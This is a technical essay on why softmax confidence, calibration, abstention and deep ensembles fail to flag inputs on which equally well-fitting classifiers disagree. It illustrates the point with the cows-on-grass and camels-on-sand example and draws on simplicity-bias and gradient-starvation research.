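# Why deep ensembles and confidence scores miss conflicts between equally fitting hypotheses

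## Equally fitting hypotheses and the three standard warning signals

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label. A training procedure, not a programmer, produces its rule by adjusting the network until its labels match those that people gave to a collection of pictures. The hope is that the rule will also label new pictures correctly.

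The collection may not determine which rule that is. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of training pictures in which every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A network can fit these pictures perfectly with a rule based on either the animal or the background. For a photograph of a cow in the desert, the animal rule returns "cow" and the background rule returns "camel", and nothing in the training data favours either answer.

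Medical data contain less clear-cut examples. Lee and colleagues mention a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin chest drain as treatment. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on the untreated patients it was meant for.

Features like the drain or the grass are usually called spurious features. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), uses the term for nonessential features, such as background, texture or secondary objects, whose link with the label tends to change when real-world data shift. The intended feature is the one the designers want the label to depend on, so which feature is spurious depends on their purpose. If someone wanted a terrain classifier and had only livestock photographs to train it on, the animal would be the spurious feature, even though the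 training set would look exactly the same.

Most research on the problem assumes that a few labelled exceptions exist, such as cows on sand, and gives them extra weight in training. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, study the harder case, which they call complete spurious correlation. In this case, the intended and the spurious feature have a correlation of exactly 1 in the training distribution, so there are no exceptions to weight, but a correlation of less than 1 in the data the classifier is later used on.

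A user would want the classifier to give a warning when shown the photograph of the cow in the desert. Engineers commonly use three warning signals: the classifier's confidence, disagreement among separately trained networks, and detectors for unfamiliar inputs. We need to identify exactly what is unusual about the photograph before we can tell what each signal could detect.

### The fitting set

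A hypothesis, or rule, is a function from inputs to labels that the model could have learned. Lee and colleagues collect the good ones into what they call the ε-optimal set. Let F be all the functions the model can represent, and L(f) the error of a function f on the training distribution, meaning the whole population of pictures from which the training examples came. Then the set is

F^ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }

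for some small ε, possibly zero. Other authors speak of a version space or a Rashomon set, with small differences in the definition. "Fitting set" will do here. In the example it contains the animal rule and the background rule, each with an error of zero.

The standard check on a classifier is to test it on held-out data, pictures from the same distribution that the engineers kept back from training. This check cannot separate the members of the fitting set, and the proof is short. Take two members f and g, with L as the plain error rate. Wherever they give different labels, at least one of them is wrong, so

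P( f(x) ≠ g(x) ) ≤ L(f) + L(g) ≤ 2ε.

When ε is zero, f and g agree on every held-out picture with probability one. When ε is 0.001, they differ on average on at most 20 of 10,000 test pictures, and their expected accuracies are within 0.1 percentage points of each other. A larger test set does not help, because it only adds more cows on grass. Lee and colleagues conclude that the training data do not give enough reason to prefer any one hypothesis in the set, and that a reasonable belief should spread over as much of the set as possible.

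### What counts as a conflict

An input x is a conflict input if the fitting set contains two functions f and g with f(x) ≠ g(x).

A conflict exists when the set of functions that fit the training data contains two that give different answers for the same input. A trained network is a single member of that set. For the cow in the desert, it returns one label, perhaps "camel", with some probability, and it could return the same label and probability even if the set contained no animal rule. Establishing a conflict requires a second function that also fits the training data and gives another answer, or at least a proof that one exists.

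A sample of functions can therefore show that a conflict exists but can't rule one out. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) makes this point about Bayesian methods, which draw many models from a probability distribution over models. It notes that counting the contradictions among the drawn models may understate the problem, because the sample will not contain every competing model.

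In a toy problem from Lee and colleagues, many more than two rules fit the training data. The inputs are points on a plane, and the training points all lie in two quadrants, the upper left with one label and the lower right with the other. Splitting the plane by the horizontal or the vertical coordinate fits the data, but so does any slanted line through the origin that runs through the two empty quadrants. A flatter line puts a given point in the upper right quadrant with the upper left class, and a steeper line puts it with the lower right class. Every point inside the two empty quadrants is therefore a conflict input, while no point in the training quadrants is one if the rules are limited to straight lines through the origin.

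Because a neural network can represent far more than straight lines, one may object that nearly every unfamiliar input counts as a conflict. This objection matters most for methods that search for conflicts. Lee and colleagues keep the set of fitting functions manageable by taking a batch of unlabelled new inputs and treating two functions as the same if they give the same labels on the whole batch. If the batch is one photograph of a cow in the desert, and the only labels are cow and camel, the enormous set of fitting functions reduces to two groups.

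Daniels and colleagues define the mix rate of such a batch as the share of new inputs on which at least two of the candidate rules disagree. If 100 out of 1,000 new photographs show cows on sand or camels on grass, the mix rate is 0.1. Unlike the definition of a conflict, the mix rate requires a short list of candidate rules that somebody cares about.

### Three kinds of input

When the candidates are the animal rule and the background rule, new pictures fall into three kinds, and the experiments on warning signals are hard to understand without distinguishing these kinds.

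| Picture | Kind of input | Animal rule | Background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cow on grass | Aligned | Cow | Cow |
| A cow on sand | Conflict | Cow | Camel |
| A cow against a blank wall | Cue-absent, for a network that relies on the background | Cow | No grass or sand to go by |

The candidate rules give the same label on aligned inputs, so which rule the network has learned affects its answer only when the rules disagree, as they do on the cow in the desert.

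A background classifier may get both the desert picture and the blank-wall picture wrong, but for different reasons. The feature it relies on is as clear in the desert picture as in any training picture of a camel, but is missing from the blank-wall picture. A signal that responds to missing evidence could therefore flag the wall picture but not the desert one, so a test with blank walls is little evidence of how well the signal works on deserts.

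Whether an input is cue-absent depends on the network. For a network that has learned the animal rule, the cow against the wall is an ordinary picture of a cow, and an empty stretch of sand is the cue-absent input. By the strict definition, the cow against the wall can also be a conflict input. A function returns a label for every input, so a background rule must return some label for this picture, and versions of the rule that fit the training data equally well may return different labels. The useful distinction is whether each rival rule's feature is present and the rules still give opposite answers. Below, "conflict input" means a picture like the cow in the desert unless stated otherwise.

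### Neighbouring terms

Several research traditions have named something close to this, and the names aren't interchangeable.

Underspecification is the broadest term. Lee and colleagues apply it to datasets. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a model. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data. This definition concerns what training could return, whereas a conflict only requires that a second, equally fitting function exist. If a pipeline always produced the background rule and never the animal rule, the cow in the desert would still be a conflict input. How much real pipelines vary is an empirical question, and D'Amour and colleagues found networks that differed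 only in their random seed but behaved differently under stress tests.

They also separate underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the best predictor on the training distribution has to use the spurious feature. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, possibly using information that the image does not contain, so a classifier that ignored the ink would lose accuracy on the training distribution. In the cows and camels example, the animal rule loses no accuracy on that distribution, so it is one of the equally fitting hypotheses.

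The Rashomon effect is an older term, which the statistician Leo Breiman took in 2001 from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. According to Marx and colleagues, Breiman was concerned with explanation. He held that if several models fit equally well but imply different accounts of how the data came about, nobody should take any one of them as the truth. The cow and camel rules are an example, since they agree on every training picture but rely on different parts of the picture.

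Predictive multiplicity, a term introduced by Marx and colleagues, does not apply to this example, although it sounds like the same idea. A problem exhibits it when competing models contradict each other on the training data. In ProPublica's COMPAS dataset on criminal reoffending, they found a model only 1% less accurate than the best one whose predictions conflicted with the best model's for over 17% of the people. They prove that the share of training examples on which a competitor can contradict the best model is at most 2R + ε, where R is the best model's training error and ε is the extra error they allow the competitor. Both are zero in the cows and camels example, so the share is zero too. An audit for predictive multiplicity would therefore find no conflict in this dataset, even though the models would still disagree about a cow in the desert.

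In the 2022 podcast interview AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later of Aligned AI, describes model splintering as what happens when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down. In his toy example, pictures of smiling people have the word "happy" written across them, pictures of unsmiling people have the word "sad", and an AI system is rewarded according to these labels. While expression and caption always match, it doesn't matter which of them the reward is about. Then the system becomes able to change the captions on the images it produces, and unsmiling faces appear with "happy" written on them. The original goal could now be extended to follow either the face or the text.

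Splintering in this sense is an event caused by new data or new abilities, while a conflict is a fixed relation between an input and a set of rules. The captioned frown was a conflict input before anyone had produced one. Armstrong's notion also applies to much more than classifiers. His continuum runs from trivial extensions of a concept, such as a car in an unfamiliar colour, to changes in the basic picture of the world, as when relativity altered what physicists meant by energy.

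He also says in the AXRP interview that counting only two continuations for the faces is a human judgment about which features are important. His example is pictures of one handwritten digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could just as well use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other fragments. Which features are worth telling apart depends on which ones stop occurring together in the new data. Separating the top digit from the bottom is useful if pictures of a zero above a one turn up, but new combinations of half-digits would call for a different division.

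### Three warning signals

Classifiers tend to fail when the data they meet differ from their training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, observe that they often fail silently, assigning a high probability to a wrong answer. Each of the three signals below is meant to warn of such failures, and there is a reasonable case for each.

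Softmax confidence is the cheapest, because the network computes it anyway. For every class k the network produces a score z_k, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The confidence is the largest of these numbers. With a score of 4 for "camel" and 0 for "cow", it is about 98%. People trust it because it separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well on ordinary test data. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen mistake. Random guessing would give 50%. They got 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 87% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Their claim is about the ranking, and they do not recommend reading a confidence of 98% as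 a 98% chance of being right.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random seeds. The seed fixes the network's starting weights and, usually, the order in which it sees the examples. Ensembles of neural networks go back at least to 1990. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the deep version in 2017 as a simple way to estimate a network's uncertainty. The user averages the members' probabilities and can also measure how far the members differ:

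disagreement = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is 1 bit for an even split between two classes and 0 for certainty. If one member gives "cow" 99% and another gives "camel" 99%, their average is an even split with an entropy of 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is only about 0.08 bits, so the disagreement is about 0.92 bits. If both members give an even split, the entropy of the average is still 1 bit, but the disagreement is zero. The disagreement term therefore distinguishes members that contradict each other from members that are all unsure.

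Deep ensembles are appealing for this problem because training forces their members to agree only on the training distribution. If different random seeds produce different hypotheses from the set that fits the training data, the ensemble is a sample from that set, and its disagreement marks the inputs where those hypotheses conflict. D'Amour and colleagues describe underspecification as a core idea in deep ensembles, and the method of Daniels and colleagues starts from an ensemble's natural diversity.

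An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector instead tests whether an input comes from the training distribution. It computes a score for each input and flags those beyond some threshold. The score can again be softmax confidence, or it can be the input's distance from the training examples in the network's internal representation, or the error an auxiliary network makes when it tries to reconstruct the input. Using softmax confidence alone, Hendrycks and Gimpel distinguished CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of unrelated scenes with an AUROC of 95%, and film reviews from product reviews equally well.

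The argument for out-of-distribution detectors is that a good held-out test result guarantees average performance only on further data from the same distribution. When data come from somewhere else, a detector can flag them so that a person can take over. It also requires no list of rival rules and no second network.

These detectors most often have to deal with covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes (p(x) changes) but the correct label for each input stays the same (p(y | x) does not change). If a farm moves its cameras from green pasture to dry country, it will start to photograph cows on sand, and the correct label will still be "cow". Starting to photograph at dusk from the original positions is also a covariate shift, but the cows still stand on grass, so the animal rule and the background rule still give the same answer.

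## What softmax confidence measures

With only two classes, the softmax formula becomes simpler. Let z be the score for "camel" minus the score for "cow", a difference known as the logit. Then

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|z|)).

Softmax confidence measures how strongly one learned function's scores favour one class on one input. With two classes, a logit difference of 0 gives a confidence of 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. The softmax formula does not include the training data or any other function that fits them.

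The probabilities must also add up to one over a fixed list of classes. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, an interactive explainer from 2023, gives the example of a digit classifier that labels a shoe as a "2" with 100% confidence because all its classes are digits. A cow-and-camel classifier likewise has no output to indicate that the training pictures leave the answer open. An even split between the two classes might indicate this, but only if the classifier produced one on conflict inputs.

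### A linear classifier with two features

Describe each picture by two numbers. The first is the background, positive for sand and negative for grass, and the second is the animal's shape, positive for a camel and negative for a cow. Let the label y be +1 for camels and −1 for cows, and suppose that every training picture has the form

x = y(a, b), with a > 0 and b > 0.

A camel on sand is then (a, b), a cow on grass is (−a, −b), and the cow in the desert is (a, −b). Logistic regression, the simplest softmax classifier, computes the logit z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ to reduce the loss log(1 + exp(−yz)).

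Any weights with w₁a + w₂b > 0 label the whole training set correctly. The background rule (1, 0) and the shape rule (0, 1) both do this, but they give opposite answers for the cow in the desert whenever a and b are positive.

Which weights does training choose? Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if some linear rule fits the data perfectly, gradient descent on this loss tends to the maximum-margin direction from any starting point. This is the direction that keeps the nearest training example as far as possible from the decision boundary. In the example, weights of length 1 have a margin of w₁a + w₂b, which is largest when the weights point along (a, b). So training leads to w = c(a, b), where c is a scale that grows as training goes on, and the logits are

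- c(a² + b²) for a camel on sand,
- c(a² − b²) for the cow in the desert.

The conflict input's logit is therefore the training logit times (a² − b²)/(a² + b²). The table uses b = 1 and a training logit of 10, which gives a confidence of 0.99995 on the training pictures. The fourth column shows the effect of doubling that logit through further training.

| Background strength a | Desert cow: logit | Desert cow: confidence | Same, at a training logit of 20 | Cow against a blank wall: confidence |
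|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.9997 | above 0.9999 | 0.73 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

The same two rules conflict in all three rows, but the confidence on the desert cow ranges from 0.5 to 0.9997, depending on how evenly matched the two features are. At a training logit of 10, the confidence drops below 0.9 only if neither feature is more than about 25% stronger than the other. Trained networks often rely mainly on whichever feature is easiest to learn (simplicity bias), so there is no particular reason to expect an even match.

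The first row is a problem for anyone who relies on confidence, because the classifier calls the desert cow a camel with near certainty. It labels the cow against the blank wall correctly, but with a confidence of only 0.73, because the feature with most of the weight is missing. Swapping the strengths, so that a = 1 and b = 3, changes the desert cow's label to "cow" and leaves the confidence at 0.9997.

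Removing the conflict barely changes the confidence. Take a = 3 and b = 1, and suppose someone training a terrain classifier adds pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass, labelled by background. The shape rule no longer fits, so the maximum-margin weights ignore shape, and the desert cow gets the full training logit of 10. Its confidence rises only from 0.9997 to 0.99995, even though the data used to fit both rules and now fit only the background rule.

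### Longer training

The logistic loss never reaches zero, so a classifier that gets every training example right can still lower the loss by increasing the norm of its weights. Soudry and colleagues show that this norm grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, without limit. Every nonzero logit grows in magnitude with it. In the second row of the table, doubling the training logit raises the confidence on the desert cow from 0.86 to 0.97, and only the exact tie in the third row stays at 0.5. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) proves a similar result for several classes: if a network follows the spurious rule, its probability for the spurious class on a conflict input tends to 1.

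In the linear example, raising a training logit from 10 to 20 takes about 22,000 times as many steps of plain gradient descent as reaching 10. Engineers may also stop training early or use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and either keeps the logits finite. The confidence on a near-tie then depends partly on a training setting unrelated to whether a second rule fits.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the length of its weights roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. On held-out pictures, the error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% while the loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because the network made fewer mistakes but was more confident in the ones that remained. These were ordinary test errors, not conflict inputs, although the growth in the logits affects both.

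The maximum-margin result depends on the training algorithm. Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, reached a different direction. If Adam took equal steps in both weights of the example, the weights would be proportional to (1, 1). The desert cow with a = 3 would then get a logit of 5 instead of 8, but the confidence would still be 99.3%.

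### Pictures that vary

Real pictures vary too much for a logit threshold to separate the desert cow from every aligned picture. A threshold at 9 works in the example only because every aligned picture has a logit of exactly 10, while the desert cow has a logit of 8. With a = 3 and b = 1, a new picture of a camel on sand that is about a quarter fainter than usual gets a logit of 7.9, so a threshold strict enough to flag the desert cow would also flag this ordinary camel.

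In *Active Learning of Robust Models*, Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) analyse a version in which both features vary randomly around their class averages. They prove that conflict inputs are, on average, closer to the decision boundary than aligned ones, so confidence carries some information about conflicts. But they show that individual conflict inputs can lie far from the boundary on the wrong side.

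In their model, confidence detects conflicts best when the two features are equally strong and training has no exceptions, because the conflict inputs are then centred on the boundary. Suppose the aligned inputs have an average logit of 10, and each feature's standard deviation is half its average strength. Flagging every input below 95% confidence would then be a useful alarm, catching about 60% of the conflict inputs and only 2% of the aligned ones. The model gives the other 40% of the conflict inputs more than 95% confidence and mislabels half of them. If further training doubles the logits, the 40% rises to about 68%.

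Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues used the average difference to choose which images to label. Their pool held 4,000 coloured digits, 10% of them from a source where the usual link between colour and label was reversed. When they ranked single images by the entropy of the predictions, which is closely related to confidence, they needed 736 labels to reach 70% accuracy on the worst-off group. They needed only 106 when they ranked whole sources by average entropy, and picking images at random never reached 60%. So single images carried a weak signal, and averaging made it much stronger. Averaging requires a record of which images came from the same source. Accuracy also improves only if the pool contains exceptions to the spurious correlation, and there are none when the correlation is complete.

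### Why calibration does not help

The confidence percentages may be too high and need correcting. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo and colleagues (2017) found that newer networks made fewer errors, but their confidence matched their accuracy less well. They recommended temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T. A T above 1 lowers the confidence and a T below 1 raises it. To choose T, an engineer freezes the network and minimises its loss on labelled examples that it did not train on. These are typically a held-out part of the training data, as Minderer and colleagues describe in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

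Under a complete spurious correlation, the held-out part contains only aligned pictures, and a classifier that follows the background gets them all right. Each picture contributes a loss of log(1 + exp(−|z|/T)), which falls as T shrinks. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves more generally that the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration set. The procedure therefore raises confidence. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the logits, which raised the confidence for the near-tie in the table from 0.86 to 0.97.

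Mattei and Loureiro say a perfect score on the calibration set probably means the set is too small, and they suggest not allowing T below 1. In this example, adding a million more aligned pictures would still give a perfect score. Limiting T would stop the confidence from rising further, but the best allowed value would be T = 1, which leaves the confidence for the desert cow at 0.9997.

Real classifiers usually make a few mistakes on held-out data, so the best T is finite and nonzero. It still reflects only the mistakes on aligned pictures. A designer who wants to recognise animals and one who wants to recognise terrain could use the same calibration set with the same labels, and would get the same T. A classifier that relies on the background would then be wrong about every desert cow for the first designer and right about every one for the second, with the same confidence.

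With two classes, temperature scaling also cannot change which inputs look most doubtful, since dividing all logits by the same number preserves their order. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that many other corrections applied after training share this limitation. A correction that learns from different data can do better. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes work by Kamath and colleagues on question answering, in which raw confidence was unreliable on questions from a new domain, and a separately trained error predictor benefited from examples from outside the original domain. For the desert cow, the equivalent would be labelled pictures of cows on sand, but anyone who has those can train the classifier on them and remove the conflict.

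### Abstaining at low confidence

Engineers often let a classifier abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold and pass those inputs to a person. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets with known spurious correlations. They trained standard networks, raised the threshold step by step, and measured accuracy on the inputs the networks still answered, both for the whole test set and for each group. A group is a combination of label and spurious attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

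| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Accuracy of the worst group as abstention rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other support device | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Mention of Christianity | Sometimes rises, sometimes falls |
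| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Abstaining improved average accuracy on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, abstaining on half of the inputs raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, the more confident the network was about a picture in the worst group, the more likely it was to be wrong.

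Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that kept the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but chose which to keep without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse on the worst groups. Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates uncertainty by repeating the prediction with different random parts of the network switched off, gave similar results.

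Their explanation uses the margin, which is the confidence score with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. Abstaining removes the margins closest to zero on both sides. They prove that for symmetric distributions of a common shape, this raises accuracy if the classifier was already right more than half the time and lowers it if the classifier was right less than half the time. Suppose a group's margins follow a normal curve with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, on a scale where 1 corresponds to 88% confidence. The classifier is right on about 31% of the group. If it abstains below 88% confidence, it is right on only about 18% of the remaining cases. With a mean of +0.5, the same threshold raises accuracy from 69% to 82%.

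Standard training sets for these datasets include some exceptions, which should make the problem milder than under a complete correlation. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) measured this effect in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet18, a fairly small image network, on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of exceptions, and tested it on the same birds pasted onto both backgrounds. With 5% exceptions, it recognised 78% of landbirds on water and 46% of waterbirds on land. With no exceptions, it recognised only 34% and 22%, compared with 99% and 94% for the same birds on their usual backgrounds.

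A rule that used only the background would have scored zero on the unusual backgrounds, so the network had learned something about the birds. But its accuracy on both groups was well below one half. If their margins are distributed roughly as Jones and colleagues assume, abstaining when confidence is low would lower accuracy on these groups.

When Jones and colleagues used the group labels to train the network to minimise the worst group's loss, abstention improved accuracy for every group. The method of abstaining hadn't changed, so the improvement came from what the network had learned. This training required knowing the groups in advance, and designers don't know them if nobody has noticed that the background predicts the label.

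### Language models

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, measured the confidence of language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. One test, HANS, used 300 sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge behind the lawyer slept" does not imply "The lawyer slept", although it contains all the same words in the same order. Half of the pairs were misleading in this way, and in the other half the second sentence did follow from the first.

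The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, was right on 86% of the pairs in e-SNLI, with an average confidence of 85%. On HANS, a less ordinary test of the same skill, it was right on only 66%, with an average confidence of 88%. The confidence figures are not strictly comparable, because e-SNLI offers three answers and HANS two. Confidence was also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on HANS, with an AUROC of 68% compared with 84% on e-SNLI. The errors on HANS were concentrated on misleading pairs, where the model confidently gave the wrong answer that the overlapping words suggested.

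Models with 4 billion parameters or more did much better. Four of them scored between 89% and 94% on HANS, and their confidence was within a few points of their accuracy in most cases. This suggests that the larger models use the intended rule. We still can't tell whether their confidence would reveal a conflict, because a model that follows the intended rule can be confident and right on a misleading pair. The evidence also comes from a single author and a small sample, and nobody has shown that the word-overlap rule fits these models' training data as well as the intended one.

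*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that all the language models it tested were overconfident, partly because of certain short word sequences in their reasoning. Suppressing those sequences brought confidence closer to accuracy than normal reasoning did. Surface features can therefore raise a language model's confidence, though the experiment did not test conflicts between two rules that both fit the data.

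### Errors under ordinary corruption

Confidence does predict many errors when pictures are blurred, dark or noisy. This is consistent with the linear example, because corruption weakens the evidence. If fog reduces both features to a fifth of their normal strength, an aligned picture's logit falls from 10 to 2, and its confidence drops to 88%.

Suppose that noise also shifts the logits of these foggy pictures at random, with a standard deviation of 1.5. About 9% of them cross zero and get the wrong label. Most of these logits end up close to zero, so fewer than 3% of the errors have a confidence above 90%, compared with about half of the correct answers. Abstaining below 90% would therefore remove nearly all the errors, but also about half the correct answers. For the desert cow with a = 3, both features are as clear as in any training picture. The logit is 8 because the classifier gives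 the background more weight, and any threshold that keeps most ordinary pictures would also keep this one.

Even under ordinary shifts, the confidence percentages are less trustworthy than the ranking of answers by confidence. Minderer and colleagues cite a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both got worse as the data moved away from the training distribution. Answers given with 90% confidence may then be right much less than 90% of the time, but still more often than answers given with 60% confidence.

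An ordinary test set can also hide the failure on conflict inputs. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test pictures are aligned and 50 show cows on sand. The classifier makes 50 low-confidence errors on the aligned pictures and gets all 50 desert cows wrong with high confidence, so its accuracy is 90%. If it abstains on the 100 least confident pictures, which include all 50 aligned errors, accuracy on the remaining 900 rises to 94.4%, but it still gets all 50 desert cows wrong.

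## Why training usually settles on one rule

In the linear example, the classifier labeled the desert cow with near certainty when one feature was much stronger than the other, and gave both labels equal probability only when the features were exactly tied. Experiments suggest that trained networks are usually closer to the first case because of simplicity bias, the tendency to rely on the easiest feature and make little or no use of others that predict the label just as well.

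### Networks that use one feature out of fifty

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because all positive examples lie on one side and all negative examples on the other. In what they call a slab feature, the two classes alternate in bands along an axis, so a feature with five bands needs four pieces.

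They built several datasets in which simple and complex features both predict the label:

- Points with 50 coordinates, one of them linear and the other 49 with five bands each.
- Points with one five-band coordinate and 49 seven-band coordinates.
- Pictures with a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class shows a zero above a car, and the other a one above a truck.

To find out which feature a trained network used, they replaced one feature in every test input with its value from another input chosen at random. This breaks the feature's link with the label and leaves everything else unchanged. They then measured how well the network's scores still separated the classes, using AUC, a ranking measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

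The result was the same for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Randomising all 49 complex coordinates at once left the AUC at 1.00, while randomising the single simple coordinate lowered it to about 0.5. In four standard image networks, shuffling the photographs likewise had no effect, while shuffling the digits lowered the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.52.

Shuffling the photographs turned about half of the test pictures into conflict inputs, such as a zero above a truck, but the distribution of logits stayed essentially the same. The networks were therefore about as confident on the conflict pictures as on the ordinary ones, even though the photograph matched the other class.

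The networks had enough data and capacity to learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple coordinate, the same networks reached 100% accuracy with the complex ones. Even with 249 complex features and one linear coordinate, the network used only the linear one. Changing the optimiser, the activation function, the amount of weight decay or dropout, or the scale of the starting weights did not change this outcome.

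The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less accurate. In one dataset, the linear coordinate could predict only 95% of the labels, while each seven-band coordinate could predict all of them. The researchers tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best for each network. The networks still relied on the linear coordinate, memorised most of the exceptions in the training set, and got about 5% of new examples wrong. So training can settle on a simple, slightly wrong rule outside the fitting set, even when a complex rule would make no errors.

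### How an easy feature holds back the others

Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Under the logistic loss, the pull of one training example on any weight is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp(yz)),

which is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. At the start of training, z is close to 0 and this factor is about 0.5 for every picture. The weights for background and shape both begin to grow, with the background weights growing faster if the background is easier to learn. Once the background has brought the logit of a camel on sand to 5, the factor for that picture is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller than at the start. The factor multiplies the pull on the shape weights too. Shape still predicts every label, but the network can hardly lower its loss any further by learning it.

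In the linear example this slows both weights equally, so shape keeps a third of the background's weight when a = 3 and b = 1. A second layer makes the outcome much more lopsided. Suppose each feature passes through two weights in a row, so that its effective weight is their product. The gradient on either of the two is proportional to the other, and a connection that is already strong therefore grows faster. If both weights of every connection start out equal, and every product starts at w₀, the effective weights are

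w₁ = w₀ exp(aτ) for the background, w₂ = w₀ exp(bτ) for the shape,

where τ increases during training, but more and more slowly as the pull of the examples shrinks. The table uses b = 1 and w₀ = 0.001, and stops training when the training logit reaches 10.

| Background strength a | Background weight | Shape weight | Desert cow's logit, two layers | Desert cow's logit, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
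| 3 | 3.33 | 0.015 | 9.97 | 8 |
| 1.2 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When the background is only 20% stronger than the shape, the confidence on the desert cow rises from 0.86 with one layer to 0.999 with two. The shape weight would have grown to 10 if the pictures had no background, but it stops at 1.6 because by then learning the background has removed most of the loss.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under a complete spurious correlation, both features are present in every example, so frequency can't explain which one the network learns. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues studied features that differ in strength and proved that, for two coupled features, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response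 to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes and a very wide network, whose output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

They also showed the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units, trained on two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary, but a penalty on large logits did. This supports the proposed mechanism, since the penalty stops the easy feature from driving the logits so high that the gradient nearly vanishes.

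Networks can also be slower to start learning complex features. Shah and colleagues proved this for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with a linear feature and a three-band feature. The positive examples of the banded feature lie on both sides of the negative ones, so the two classes have the same average position. Early in training, the network is still roughly linear, so it gains nothing from the banded feature and learns almost entirely from the linear one. By the time it classifies nearly every example correctly, the weights on the banded feature have barely moved from their starting values.

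### Which feature wins

Simplicity bias would be of limited use for prediction if the easiest feature differed between networks. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with pictures of simple shapes that varied in colour, shape, size and orientation. In the training pictures, these four cues varied together, so any one of them gave the right label. The researchers trained three network designs, including a vision transformer, from ten random starting points each. They then tested the networks on pictures with every combination of the cues to see which cue each network followed.

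All three designs relied mainly on colour, and close to 100% of the labels they gave the test pictures followed it. Two of the designs matched the other cues only at the chance rate of one in three. The third, a ResNet20, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little between starting points.

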